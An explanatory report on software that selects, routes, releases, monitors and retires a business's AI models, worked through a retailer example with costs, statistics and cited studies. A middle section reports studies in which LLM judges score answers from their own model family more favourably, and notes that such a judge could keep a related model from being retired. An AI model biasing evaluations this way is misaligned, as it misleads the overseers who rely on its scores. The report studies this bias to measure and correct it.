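# AI platforms that select, deploy, retrain and retire other AI systems in business operations

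## What these platforms are and what they need to know

A managing platform is software that makes and carries out decisions about the other AI models a business uses. It picks which model does a job, deploys new versions, starts retraining when a model gets worse, and retires models the business no longer needs. Large companies have automated parts of this work for years with schedules and scripts. More recently, AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, have begun to make some of the decisions. At YouTube, Meta and LinkedIn, agents now redesign parts of the models they manage.

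The example throughout is an online retailer with 40 models. One scores every order for fraud at checkout, another answers customers' questions in a chat window, and the rest do jobs such as forecasting demand, ranking search results and estimating delivery dates. The retailer trained the fraud model on its own past orders, and often learns whether a score was right only weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a charge. The chat assistant is an agent that runs on an outside vendor's language model, so the vendor decides when the underlying model changes. Both are managed models, a term that covers any model, or agent built on one, whose selection, release, retraining or retirement the platform decides.

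The model lifecycle is the sequence of selection, deployment, monitoring, retraining and retirement. For the fraud model, the version that now scores orders is the incumbent, and a candidate that the data team tests to replace it is the challenger. The challenger must pass a test called a release gate before it receives more live traffic. The platform may then run a canary release, which gives the challenger one order in a hundred while the incumbent handles the rest. If the challenger blocks honest customers, a rollback returns its traffic to the incumbent.

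If the model does well and takes over, the danger from then on is drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, calls the first data drift and the second concept drift. A Christmas sale that brings in first-time buyers with large baskets causes data drift. Concept drift occurs if fraudsters stop buying phones with stolen cards and switch to small gift-card orders, so that an order that used to be safe no longer is. Because disputed charges arrive so late, the platform has to watch a proxy metric, a fast, measurable stand-in for the result the business wants. One option is the share of orders that the model holds for review, which the platform can count within the hour, whereas the money lost to fraud takes months to add up.

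A checkpoint is a point where the platform must wait for a person's decision. The blast radius of a wrong action is the number of users, systems or decisions it can affect before somebody stops it. A faulty challenger in a one-percent canary release can get at most one order in a hundred wrong, but if the platform releases it to all traffic at midnight, it can get every order wrong until morning.

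At the extreme, a platform would make every decision about all 40 models, including which to use and when to release, retrain and retire them, without any human checkpoint. Most current tools do only part of this. Some monitor every model but make no decisions, while others retrain models automatically but leave the release decision to an engineer.

### Rules, statistical procedures and agents

The information a platform needs depends on the kind of software that makes its decisions. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, which ties an action to a condition set in advance, such as retraining a retailer's fraud model every Monday. This rule needs only a calendar. Anyone can read it and predict what it will do, but it runs whether or not anything has changed. If fraudsters change their tactics on a Tuesday, the retailer waits six days for a retrained model, and in a month when tactics don't change,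 it pays for four retrainings it didn't need.

A statistical procedure computes a number from live data and acts on it. Suppose the incumbent model normally holds 2% of orders for review, and last week it held 2.3% of 50,000. If nothing had changed, the weekly share would vary around 2% with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 50,000), or about 0.06 percentage points. The rise is nearly five standard errors, so a procedure with a threshold of three would start retraining. That threshold would produce a false alarm about once in 370 weeks with no real change, or once in seven years, provided that orders are independent of one another, which they are not during a big sale. The size of the rise does not identify its cause, which could be a wave of fraud, a sale, or a software update that broke the currency field. Retraining may help against fraud, but it does harm if the field is broken, because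 the new model learns from corrupt data.

An AI agent can investigate the same alert. It queries the order table, reads the log of recent software changes, finds that one system began sending prices in cents instead of euros on Tuesday, and opens a repair ticket instead of starting a retraining. It can do this without anyone having foreseen the case. But an agent can also reason its way to a wrong conclusion, and it may treat an identical alert differently next time. Somebody has to measure its error rate in trials, because no formula gives it.

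Working systems combine fixed rules, automated evaluation and human approval. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a small demonstration with six human-resources agents on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents. A calendar rule flags any agent last evaluated more than seven days ago. An automated evaluation then scores the agent, and the system is designed to demote it if a score falls below a threshold. A person approves each promotion to full production use.

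### From model search to agents

Model building was the first part of the lifecycle to be automated. Early tools, known as AutoML, chose the algorithm and tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer fixes before training begins, as Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues note in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025). Given last year's orders, such a tool would try many combinations and return the classifier that did best on held-back data. People still had to deploy that classifier in the checkout.

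MLOps is the practice of running models as maintained software. It grew out of DevOps, a term the consultant Patrick Debois coined in 2009 for bringing software development closer to the running of the finished product. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose data scientists train a model of rider demand, which engineers must then rebuild to production standards, a process that takes weeks. MLOps replaced this handover with pipelines, which are code that prepares the data and then trains, tests and redeploys the model in the same way each time. The pipelines also record which version of the data was used for each version of the model.

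MLOps automated the steps of release and retraining, but engineers still largely decided when to do either, by setting schedules and thresholds or by waiting for an alarm. The operations chapter of *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practicum for applied researchers, describes a setup in which detected drift either starts retraining or notifies an engineer. Naveed and colleagues define even "fully automated" monitoring as software that finds problems and raises alerts without human help, which doesn't include responding to those alerts.

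Agents then took over writing the code itself, including the pipelines. They reached the later stages of the work last. Rahman and colleagues screened 587 papers, selected 45 data-science agents, and sorted them by the stages they covered, from understanding the business problem to deployment and monitoring. Most could explore data and draw charts. Deployment and monitoring was the least covered stage. Only DS-Agent was classified as reaching it, though the survey also describes AutoML-Agent as producing models ready to deploy. All 45 worked on fixed, offline data sets, and none showed automated drift detection or incremental retraining.

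*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 tasks based on 31 public machine-learning code repositories. The tasks cover serving, monitoring and release controls as well as training. An agent gets a request in plain words and a frozen copy of the code, and hidden tests check whether its change works without breaking anything else. The benchmark also includes a plausible bad solution to each task, such as a governance check that can never fail, and the tests must be able to catch it. The best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of the 187 scored tasks and passed 68.7% of the individual tests. Monitoring was among the stages where coding agents did best, but several had trouble with serving and preparing input features.

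The survey counted how many systems attempted a stage, while the benchmark measures how often they succeed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, monitoring has gone from a stage that almost no system attempted to one of the stronger ones. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5, so the 31% probably understates what agents can do now. In 57% of Codex's failed tasks, the main fault was code that did the wrong thing, rather than a missing file or a syntax error. In a drift monitor, that fault is worse than a crash because nobody notices when an alarm fails to go off. The benchmark also doesn't test operating decisions. Agents have to write a monitor or a release check, but they never have to run a set of live models for three months and choose when to retrain.

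Other work from the same autumn moves in that direction. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), agents build models from scratch for looking after industrial equipment, and are scored on how well those models run on equipment the agents have never seen. *AgentWare* (2026) automatically deploys, observes and evaluates agent applications on hardware ranging from small local devices to cloud servers. Another language model scores correctness, and the developers plan to back up its scores with deterministic checks.

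### The model register

Whatever makes the decision uses the model register, which records every model's version, owner, data, permissions, users and current status. The table shows what the retailer's register might contain for the fraud model and what goes wrong when an entry is missing or wrong.

| Field | Entry for the fraud model | If the entry is missing or stale |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, with its code, settings and release date | A rollback restores the wrong model, or finds none to restore |
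| Owner | Payments risk team, with a named person on call | Alarms and approval requests reach nobody |
| Training data | Orders from May to October, with disputes known by early November | The platform has no baseline for measuring drift, and cannot trace which models learned from a corrupt table |
| Permissions | May read orders and payments and put an order on hold; may not cancel one | A replacement gets too few rights to work, or more than the job needs |
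| Dependent systems | Checkout, warehouse queue, refund model | A change or a retirement breaks a system that nobody thought to warn |
| Live metrics | Share of orders held, response time, confirmed fraud by week, each with the time of measurement | A challenger wins or loses against a score that is months old |
| Status | In production | The platform sends traffic to a withdrawn model, or pays to retrain one that nobody uses |

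A stale entry is a harder problem than a missing one, because a careful platform can refuse to act until a missing entry is filled in, but a stale entry looks exactly like a good one. Suppose the refunds team began using the fraud score in June without telling anyone, so the register still lists only the checkout and the warehouse as users. In September the platform brings in a challenger that catches more fraud but reports its scores from 0 to 100, where the incumbent used 0 to 1. The platform adapts the two listed systems to the new scale, but not the refund model. When the refund model receives a score of 3 for an ordinary customer, it still treats 1 as certain fraud, so it stops all refunds. Every step was correct given the register. A better statistical test or a more capable agent would not have helped unless it had looked for other users outside the register.

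The chat assistant's version field needs more than the version number of the vendor's language model, because the assistant's behaviour also depends on the prompt (the standing instructions that the retailer wrote for it), the tools it can call and the help pages it can search. DataRobot, a maker of AI software, has added a central registry that keeps prompts under version control, so a team can compare and trace edits to them as it would edits to code.

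The full sample record from Kang and Wang's demonstration lists an agent's name, underlying model, version, tools and lifecycle state. It also gives the agent's latest scores, with the time and number of evaluations, and its lineage, meaning which version it replaced and which has replaced it. To keep records current, they propose that software flag and re-evaluate any agent last evaluated more than a set number of days ago. An agent that fails is marked "deprecated", which warns other systems not to use it. Kang and Wang set the limit to seven days, and since no agent went that long without a test, they checked the mechanism by backdating the records.

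The paper's sample record has no entry for an owner or for dependent systems, although the paper's rule for retiring an agent requires that every system using it has moved elsewhere. The record also gives one agent's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the paper's list of agents gives it as Sonnet 4. Another agent is marked "pass" with a correctness score of 0.80, below the stated minimum of 0.90. These errors are small in a proof of concept with six agents and five test prompts each in the first round, but they are the kind that would mislead a platform. A seven-day limit on the age of records would not catch either error, because both records were recent.

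A time limit covers test scores, but records of permissions and dependent systems go out of date when someone elsewhere in the company changes something. This can be fixed by reading the information from the systems themselves. For example, access logs show which programs called the fraud model last week, even if nobody wrote them down.

### How many companies have a complete inventory

Few companies could give a platform such a register today. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026), a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, reports that 18% of organisations have a complete AI inventory. Only 27% know where their AI is in use, and 12% have what IBM calls orchestration platforms, software that coordinates models and agents from one place and enforces rules as they run. The respondents expect to manage nearly four times as many AI assets by 2030.

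The report's summary gives 18% as the share of companies with a complete inventory, while the main text gives it as the share with a current one. A platform needs an inventory that is both. An inventory also contains less than a register. For example, a list of 40 models with their owners would count as complete but leave out permissions and dependent systems. Both points suggest that fewer than 18% of companies have records that could support automated decisions. However, the figure comes from executives' own estimates in late 2025 and early 2026, and IBM sells software and consulting for the problem it measured.

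IBM's interest matters more for another finding, that companies in the top quarter for AI governance and orchestration are 13 times as likely to be scaling up AI as those in the bottom quarter. The survey measured companies only once, and the ones that buy such platforms may be those that are already good at running AI.

In a separate IBM study, reported by IT-Online, 70% of 2,000 technology executives said that teams in their business deploy technology faster than the IT department can track. They expect 38% more AI agents by 2027. A manually updated register falls behind under those conditions, and commercial tools have addressed this problem first.

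### What commercial products automate

Agent Management, from the software company Dataiku, is a useful example because Dataiku is fairly open about the product's limits. It was close to general release in late September, according to LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026). An administrator supplies credentials for the services where the company's teams build agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Gemini Enterprise. The software scans those services and builds a single inventory that lists each agent's owner and purpose. According to the product page for Dataiku's *Agent Management*, it also collects traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did, and uses them to calculate the number of active users and the cost of the text the agent processed. It sends an alert when a metric deviates from its expected range and repeats tests on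 a schedule. Techzine, a trade publication, adds that it measures agents against business targets and starts governance workflows when an agent crosses a risk threshold.

The product fills in much of the register and keeps part of it up to date, but it decides very little. The page mentions no function that picks a replacement for a failing agent, retrains a model or moves traffic between versions. A person can stop an agent from the central screen, but only on some of the connected services. This is because the software does not sit between agents and their users, so the service that hosts a running agent keeps control of it. How much the inventory contains depends on what each service exposes. The product covers agents, so the retailer's chat assistant would appear in the inventory, but the fraud model, a classifier with no agent around it, presumably would not.

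Cobuild, another Dataiku product, works at the other end of the lifecycle. A user describes a business problem in ordinary language, and an agent finds the data and builds the pipelines, models and further agents to solve it. Dataiku (2026) presents the result as a visual flow that people can inspect, edit and approve before anything reaches production. That approval is a checkpoint in the strict sense, but the steps before it have none. Spectro Cloud, which sells software for managing computing clusters, limits the damage an agent can do rather than making lifecycle decisions. Spectro Cloud's *Announcing Agent Launchpad* describes isolated environments for agents and credentials that expire quickly and cover only the task at hand. It also describes a full playback of each run, which helps people find out afterwards what happened.

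Most of these products do not link test results to changes in a model's or agent's status. Kang and Wang observe that the Amazon, Microsoft and MLflow registries all track status but leave it to outside software to make that link. An agent can therefore reach production without a test, stay there for months after its last one, or remain listed as live after a newer version has replaced it. Kang and Wang added scheduled functions that read the scores from the register and change the status when a score crosses a threshold. A company with engineers to spare could do the same for its own models, automating a good part of monitoring and demotion with components already on the market.

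## Choosing which model does a job

A platform that demotes a failing agent needs a replacement. For the retailer's chat assistant, the search starts with the task and its constraints: answer questions about orders and returns in four languages, start replying within two seconds, and keep customer data inside the EU. A model that breaks any constraint is ineligible, however well it scores on the rest.

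The platform then assembles candidate models, including the incumbent, and tests them offline on the same past questions (say, 500) for which staff have agreed on the right answers. If the best challenger outperforms the incumbent, it takes over the job, usually after a canary release.

The retailer can choose one model for the whole job, so that every customer talks to the same model until the platform reviews the choice. Or it can use routing, where software picks a model for each request as it arrives. Routing is appealing for customer chat because "where is my parcel?" and a dispute over a partly refunded bundle arrive through the same chat window, and only the dispute seems to need an expensive model.

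### The cost of an error

Either way, the platform has to trade price against mistakes. A simple rule puts both in the same unit:

expected cost per request = price per request + error rate × cost of an error

Suppose one model costs $0.002 per customer question and gets 8% wrong, and another costs $0.03 and gets 3% wrong. The second costs $0.028 more per question and avoids five errors in every hundred, so it is cheaper overall if an error costs more than $0.028 / 0.05 = $0.56. If a wrong answer only makes the customer ask again, at a cost of perhaps ten cents, the total cost per question is $0.010 for the first model and $0.033 for the second. If a wrong answer leads to a $5 phone call, the totals are $0.40 and $0.18.

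The cost of an error is hard to determine. An accuracy score counts a wrong opening time and a wrongly promised refund as one error each, although the refund may cost a hundred times as much. A well-designed platform estimates the rate and cost of each kind of error, multiplies the two, and adds up the results.

The error rates are uncertain too. Suppose the cheap model gets 40 of 500 questions wrong and the expensive one 15. If they share 10 of those errors, there are 30 questions that only the cheap model gets wrong and 5 that only the expensive one does, and the 95% interval for the true difference in error rates runs from about 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The break-even cost of an error could then be anywhere from $0.38 to $1.03. If the retailer puts the cost of an error at 70 cents, 500 questions are too few to show which model costs less overall.

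### Routing each request

A learned router applies the cost rule to one question at a time. Engineers train it on past questions to predict, for each model, the probability q of a correct answer and the cost c of producing the answer. The router then picks the model with the highest q − λc, where λ is the weight given to cost. This choice also minimises the expected cost above if λ is 1 divided by the cost of an error, so a retailer that knows what its errors cost can calculate λ directly. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software framework with more than 16 routers, scores them all by a weighted difference of this kind.

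These routers have not done well in benchmarks. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. The leading methods scored almost the same, and several recent ones, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than using the best single model for everything. In a table from *The Routing Plateau* (2026), six methods all score between 0.664 and 0.675 when cost is given no weight.

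In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a random choice between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. They weighted the choice so that the average cost was the same. On 800 test questions, no router beat the random choice. The worst scored 10.5 points lower, and the best, which the researchers had fitted to their own training data, was statistically level with it.

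An expensive model helps most on moderately difficult questions. If a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ is the logistic function, raising ability from 0 to 2 adds 46 percentage points at difficulty 1 but only 4 at difficulty 5, where both models usually fail. A router that maximises accuracy for the money spent therefore leaves the hardest questions with the cheap model. Wang and colleagues consider this a defect because they think users would want the stronger model to try. The router's choice is right for a retailer that pays only for errors avoided, though passing such questions to a person may be better.

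Other faults are harder to defend. Five of the settings tended to send questions with long expected answers to cheaper models, although those questions were usually harder. Most routers sent nearly everything from one source, such as a set of maths problems, to the same model, however hard each problem was. Most also spread traffic over many models that cost more than an equally accurate alternative. Even with perfect information about difficulty, a router gained at most one point from having more than two models. The researchers' own two-model router avoided these faults but was still no more accurate than the coin, because Flash trailed Opus by only 1.6 points at 4% of the price, which left little for any router to gain.

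Li and colleagues are more hopeful about large pools. They found that models have different strengths, and that an ideal router, which picked a correct model whenever the pool had one, would do far better than any existing router. Much of the gap came from questions that only a few models could answer. When at most three models were right, two of the leading routers picked one of them less than a quarter of the time. The two studies disagree partly because their pools differed. Li and colleagues saw the different strengths most clearly among 20 small models of similar size, some of them specialised in code or mathematics, while Wang and colleagues mixed cheap and expensive general-purpose models. A retailer choosing among current commercial models has a pool more like the one Wang and colleagues used. All these tests also used benchmark questions, which may be harder to sort than the questions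 a shop receives. The retailer could run the coin-toss comparison on its 500 questions at little cost before paying for a router.

### Cascades and bandits

A router estimates how hard a question is before any model has tried it, whereas a cascade tries the cheap model first and sends the question to a stronger model if a check finds the answer uncertain. FrugalGPT, one of the methods in Li and colleagues' benchmark, works this way. Suppose the retailer's check sends 20% of questions to the expensive model, including three quarters of those the cheap model gets wrong, and the expensive model fails on a tenth of the questions it receives. The cascade then costs $0.002 + 0.2 × $0.03 = $0.008 per question. Its error rate is 4%, with two percentage points from the cheap model's errors that the check missed and two from questions the expensive model got wrong.

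| Cost of an error | Cheap model only | Expensive model only | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.010 | $0.033 | $0.012 |
| $0.56 | $0.047 | $0.047 | $0.030 |
| $1.00 | $0.082 | $0.060 | $0.048 |
| $5.00 | $0.402 | $0.180 | $0.208 |

With these numbers, the cascade is the cheapest option when an error costs between $0.15 and $2.20. Its benefit depends on how well the check chooses which questions to send to the next model. If it chose a random 20%, the error rate would be 7% and most of the benefit would disappear. The result is nearly as bad when a model is confidently wrong. Customers whose questions go to the next model also have to wait for two answers.

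Routers and cascades rely on measurements that engineers made beforehand, while a bandit algorithm learns from live traffic. It sends more requests to the model that performs best but keeps testing the others. One standard rule adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each model's average score so far, where t is the total number of requests and n is the number that model has handled. The next request goes to the model with the highest total. After 10,000 requests, a model that has handled 9,000 with an average of 0.92 has a total of 0.965. A rival that has handled 1,000 with an average of 0.85 has a total of 0.986, so it gets the next request. Its bonus shrinks as it handles more requests, so if it keeps doing worse, it will receive few more.

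*ParetoBandit* (2026) adapts the idea to language models. Its router also uses the content of the customer's request, keeps spending under a ceiling set by the operator, and adjusts when a model's quality or price changes. It gets a result only for the model it picked, because running every model on every request would multiply the cost. Staying within a spending limit is also difficult because the length of an answer, which affects its cost, is hard to predict. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) deals with services that stop when the money runs out, where one very long answer can use up the budget for every later task. Its algorithm weighs the chance of solving the present task against the risk of leaving too little money for later ones.

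Bandits suit jobs with quick feedback. The chat assistant is one such job if the platform measures, say, how many customers come back with the same question within a day. Feedback on the fraud model is too slow and incomplete, because disputes take weeks to arrive and the retailer never finds out whether an order it blocked was legitimate.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

Each of these methods depends on measured scores, and picking the highest score tends to overstate how good the winner is. Five language models, five prompts and four settings make 100 candidates for the chat assistant. Suppose all 100 have a true accuracy of 92%. On 500 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 95%. It will seem to have cut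 errors from 8% to 5%, and at $5 an error the cost rule would let the platform pay 15 cents more per question for no real improvement.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Real differences between candidates make it milder. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as (1 − h²)σκ, plus a term for measurement error shared by all the candidates, which averages zero on a fresh set of questions. Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, which is 2.5 for a hundred. With a hundred candidates, the expected overstatement is 2.5 standard errors if none of the variance is real and about 1.8 if half of it is.

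The winner's curse can occur even with a single challenger. If a challenger is worse than the incumbent by exactly one standard error, a platform that accepts any positive measured gain will accept it 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. A platform that tries a new challenger every week will accept some worse models each year, each with a test result showing an improvement.

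Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck raises the top scores on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly re-ranked the models on random subsets of the tasks and estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. This is well below 2.5 standard errors (about 4.5 points) because the models differ in ability and tend to fail the same tasks. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The test couldn't separate the 13 models in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, luck's estimated contribution to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

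The remedy is a held-out test, in which the platform scores the winner again on questions that played no part in the choice. In the retailer's case, the winner's score would fall back to about 92% on 500 new questions. A larger first test helps much less, because the overstatement shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. The retailer would need more than 18,000 questions to bring it below half a point. Xu and colleagues used the held-out method to check their correction, choosing winners on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it.

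A held-out set works only once, because if the winner fails on it and the platform tries the runner-up on the same questions, the set becomes part of the selection. Chat logs supply new questions every day, but staff still have to agree on the answers. A held-out set also doesn't help when the platform chooses by predicted outcome and the prediction model has the wrong mathematical form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight line predicts past results accurately, even on held-out data, but the option it ranks highest is worth nothing.

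### AI judges and their own families

Few companies can pay people to grade thousands of chat answers, so companies use another language model as the judge. *ParetoBandit* used such a judge to produce the reward scores in its experiments. The judge also comes from a vendor and may be related to one of the candidate models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether that makes a difference. They used four families of downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each compare answers from every pair of families. The 194 prompts, six pairs, two orders of presentation and four judges produced 9,312 judgments. Answers from a judge's own family came from a different model in that family, so no judge saw its own answers.

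The researchers measured favouritism by holding the candidate model fixed and changing the judge. Checking only whether the Qwen judge picks Qwen answers over others would confuse favouritism with quality. By that measure Qwen looks biased by 16 points and Yi hardly at all, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the candidate fixed, Qwen answers won 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points, and Yi's lift was the same. All four families had a positive lift, between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than that average.

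The effect hardly changed when the analysis included human verdicts on a subset of the answers, so real differences in quality probably don't explain it. Familiarity may explain part of it. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to that judge, per word fragment, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

In other studies, the bias varies more between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controls for quality and finds that GPT and Claude judges favour their families, while Llama 3 8B marks its own answers down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own. The judges in all three studies are now old. A platform has to measure the bias of the judge it uses, ideally against human verdicts, because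 it can't assume a standard correction. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this bias by subtracting a reference judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score.

Hiding the model names is the easiest precaution, but a weak one. *UDA* (2025) describes earlier work in which large models favoured their own answers more when the names were hidden than when they were shown. An answer's style can still reveal which model family it came from. It is safer to use judges unrelated to any candidate or, if there are none, a panel with one judge from each candidate's family. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

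Even a balanced panel can be unreliable. In the same experiment, 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the two answers swapped places, and the panel agreed with human consensus only 57.1% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a flip as a tie removes the order effect but discards much of the data. For part of the test, the retailer can replace the judge with a script that checks quoted refunds against the order system. Later in the lifecycle, a biased judge's scores might also keep a related model from being retired.

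### Vendors that choose among their own models

A company that sells both models and the software that chooses among them earns more from some choices than from others. This conflict of interest is clearest when the company limits which models the software can pick. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions in *RouterArena*. The router inside OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate than the others but cost much more, which they attribute to a pool limited to OpenAI's own models. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also offered only OpenAI models through its Azure router at the time.

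Restricting the pool of models costs money, whatever the motive. Wang and colleagues tested Nadir, a routing service that offered only Claude models. Any setting that saved money had to use Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5 as the cheap option, and the wider market offered better value than either. The cost rule can't correct for this because it ranks only the models on its list.

Favouritism inside a mixed pool would be harder to spot, and these benchmarks didn't test for it. A vendor could favour its own models through a default setting or by supplying a judge model from the same family. It could fairly reply that it knows its own models best and can tune prompts and caching to them, which may lower the real cost. The retailer can check for favouritism by adding a few outside models to its own offline test and grading the answers with an unrelated judge. It also needs the router's log of which model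 handled each request, and should ask for this in the contract.

### How long a choice lasts

Even a sound choice of model goes out of date quickly, because the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

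Other estimates show slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Epoch follows the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data were too limited to test Epoch's figure.

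If the price of each chat model's level of performance fell at Epoch's rate, the break-even cost of an error under the cost rule would drop from $0.56 to about $0.04 in a year, and the more accurate model would be the better choice for almost every job. At Zhu's rate, the break-even cost would still be $0.34. Epoch's rate is the better guide for a buyer who can switch freely to the cheapest model, provided that benchmark scores predict performance on the buyer's own work.

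A company gets these savings only if it switches models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed every model sold through OpenRouter and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year because new models arrived, while the list prices of existing ones rarely changed. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and kept about 4% after a year. OpenRouter's customers can switch by changing one line of code, so most businesses probably switch more slowly. The pace also depends on the job. Models used for programming lost half their share in nine weeks, while those used for translation showed no decline.

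The more a business spends on a model, the more often it makes sense to review the choice. At 10,000 questions a day, the expensive chat model costs the retailer $300 a day. If an equally good model is available for 47% less three months later, switching saves $141 a day, and a selection round that costs $5,000 in staff time and test runs pays for itself in five weeks. If the retailer were using the cheap model instead, the same percentage saving would be $9.40 a day, and the round would take almost a year and a half to pay for itself.

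## Putting a new version into service

Suppose the retailer's latest selection round has produced a challenger for the chat assistant, a cheaper language model with a prompt rewritten to suit it. The challenger did well on 500 new questions, but in service it will get questions that no test set contains, and it will call the live order and payment systems. Platforms usually expose a new version to real conditions in steps, deciding after each one whether to continue, wait or go back.

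### Freezing the exact version

The platform first has to record exactly what it is releasing. For the chat assistant, it stores the vendor's model identifier, the prompt, the tools and the settings together as one numbered version that nobody can edit afterwards. *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, Microsoft's October 2026 guide to releasing agents on its Foundry service, centres on the rule that teams should promote only the exact version they tested. Microsoft found that teams easily overlook this rule.

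According to Microsoft's documentation, every change to a Foundry agent, even a single prompt edit, creates a new version, and all traffic goes to the newest version unless someone has pinned it to another. A new version can therefore reach customers as soon as a developer creates it, before any test has run. Microsoft advises teams to pin the current version before creating a new one.

Tests that refer to "the latest version" cause similar trouble. Say the release pipeline starts testing the latest version, number 7. While the tests run, a colleague corrects a typo in the prompt, which creates number 8. If the pipeline then promotes "latest", customers get the untested number 8. Recording the candidate's number at the start and using it for both testing and promotion prevents this. Foundry also has a draft flag that keeps a candidate out of "latest", but Microsoft leaves it off by default.

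Ordinary deployment checks don't catch a wrong version. The blog post *The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent* (El Bruno, 2026) describes a morning lost to sample agents on Foundry. The deployment had succeeded, the agents were running, and there were no errors. But when El Bruno asked one of them who it was, it said it was ChatGPT instead of giving the answer in its instructions. El Bruno had deployed from the wrong revision of the code.

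When a system uses several agents, the team has to freeze their versions as a set. If one agent passes questions about orders to a second agent and questions about returns to a third, and each has an old and a new version, there are eight possible combinations, and the team has probably tested two. Microsoft also treats every region as a separate release, because the available models, tools and settings can differ.

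The retailer can't freeze a model it doesn't own. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn that vendors' models may change without notice. They write about industrial plants, but their advice to log the model identifier with every decision and replay a set of recorded cases after each update also suits a shop. The replay should check whether each result is acceptable, not whether its wording matches the old answer.

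### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the challenger receives live inputs but nobody uses its outputs. The platform measures how fast the challenger responds, how often it crashes or returns unreadable output, and how often it disagrees with the incumbent. The platform stops the release if the challenger breaks a fixed limit, such as the chat assistant's two-second limit for starting a reply.

Shadow runs work well for the fraud model. Suppose the two versions disagree on 400 of a week's 50,000 orders. The challenger would have blocked 250 that the incumbent let through, and the incumbent blocked 150 that the challenger would have let through. Because the 250 orders shipped, disputes over the following weeks will show how many were fraudulent and how many honest customers the challenger would have turned away. The 150 blocked orders can't produce disputes, so the retailer can learn about orders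 like those only by letting some through in a live test.

Shadow runs work less well for the chat assistant. After the first answer, the customer replies to what the incumbent wrote, so the challenger never continues a conversation of its own. The challenger also mustn't issue real refunds, because the incumbent is already issuing them. The platform has to give it simulated tools, so the shadow run cannot test whether the real ones work.

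Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports shadow tests in over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning in 2025. The fully automatic version of these tests mainly checks for shifts in the model's predictions. A shift may indicate a fault, but an improved model should also give different predictions from the old one, so the size of the shift alone isn't enough to decide whether to continue the deployment.

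### Canary releases and randomised comparisons

The canary release is the first step at which the new version can give customers a bad answer. The platform randomly picks which customers get the new version and compares their results with those of customers who use the incumbent during the same hours. If it used the incumbent's results from the week before, it could not separate the effect of the new version from that of a sale or a postal strike. The platform should randomize by customer rather than by question, so that nobody switches assistants halfway through a conversation.

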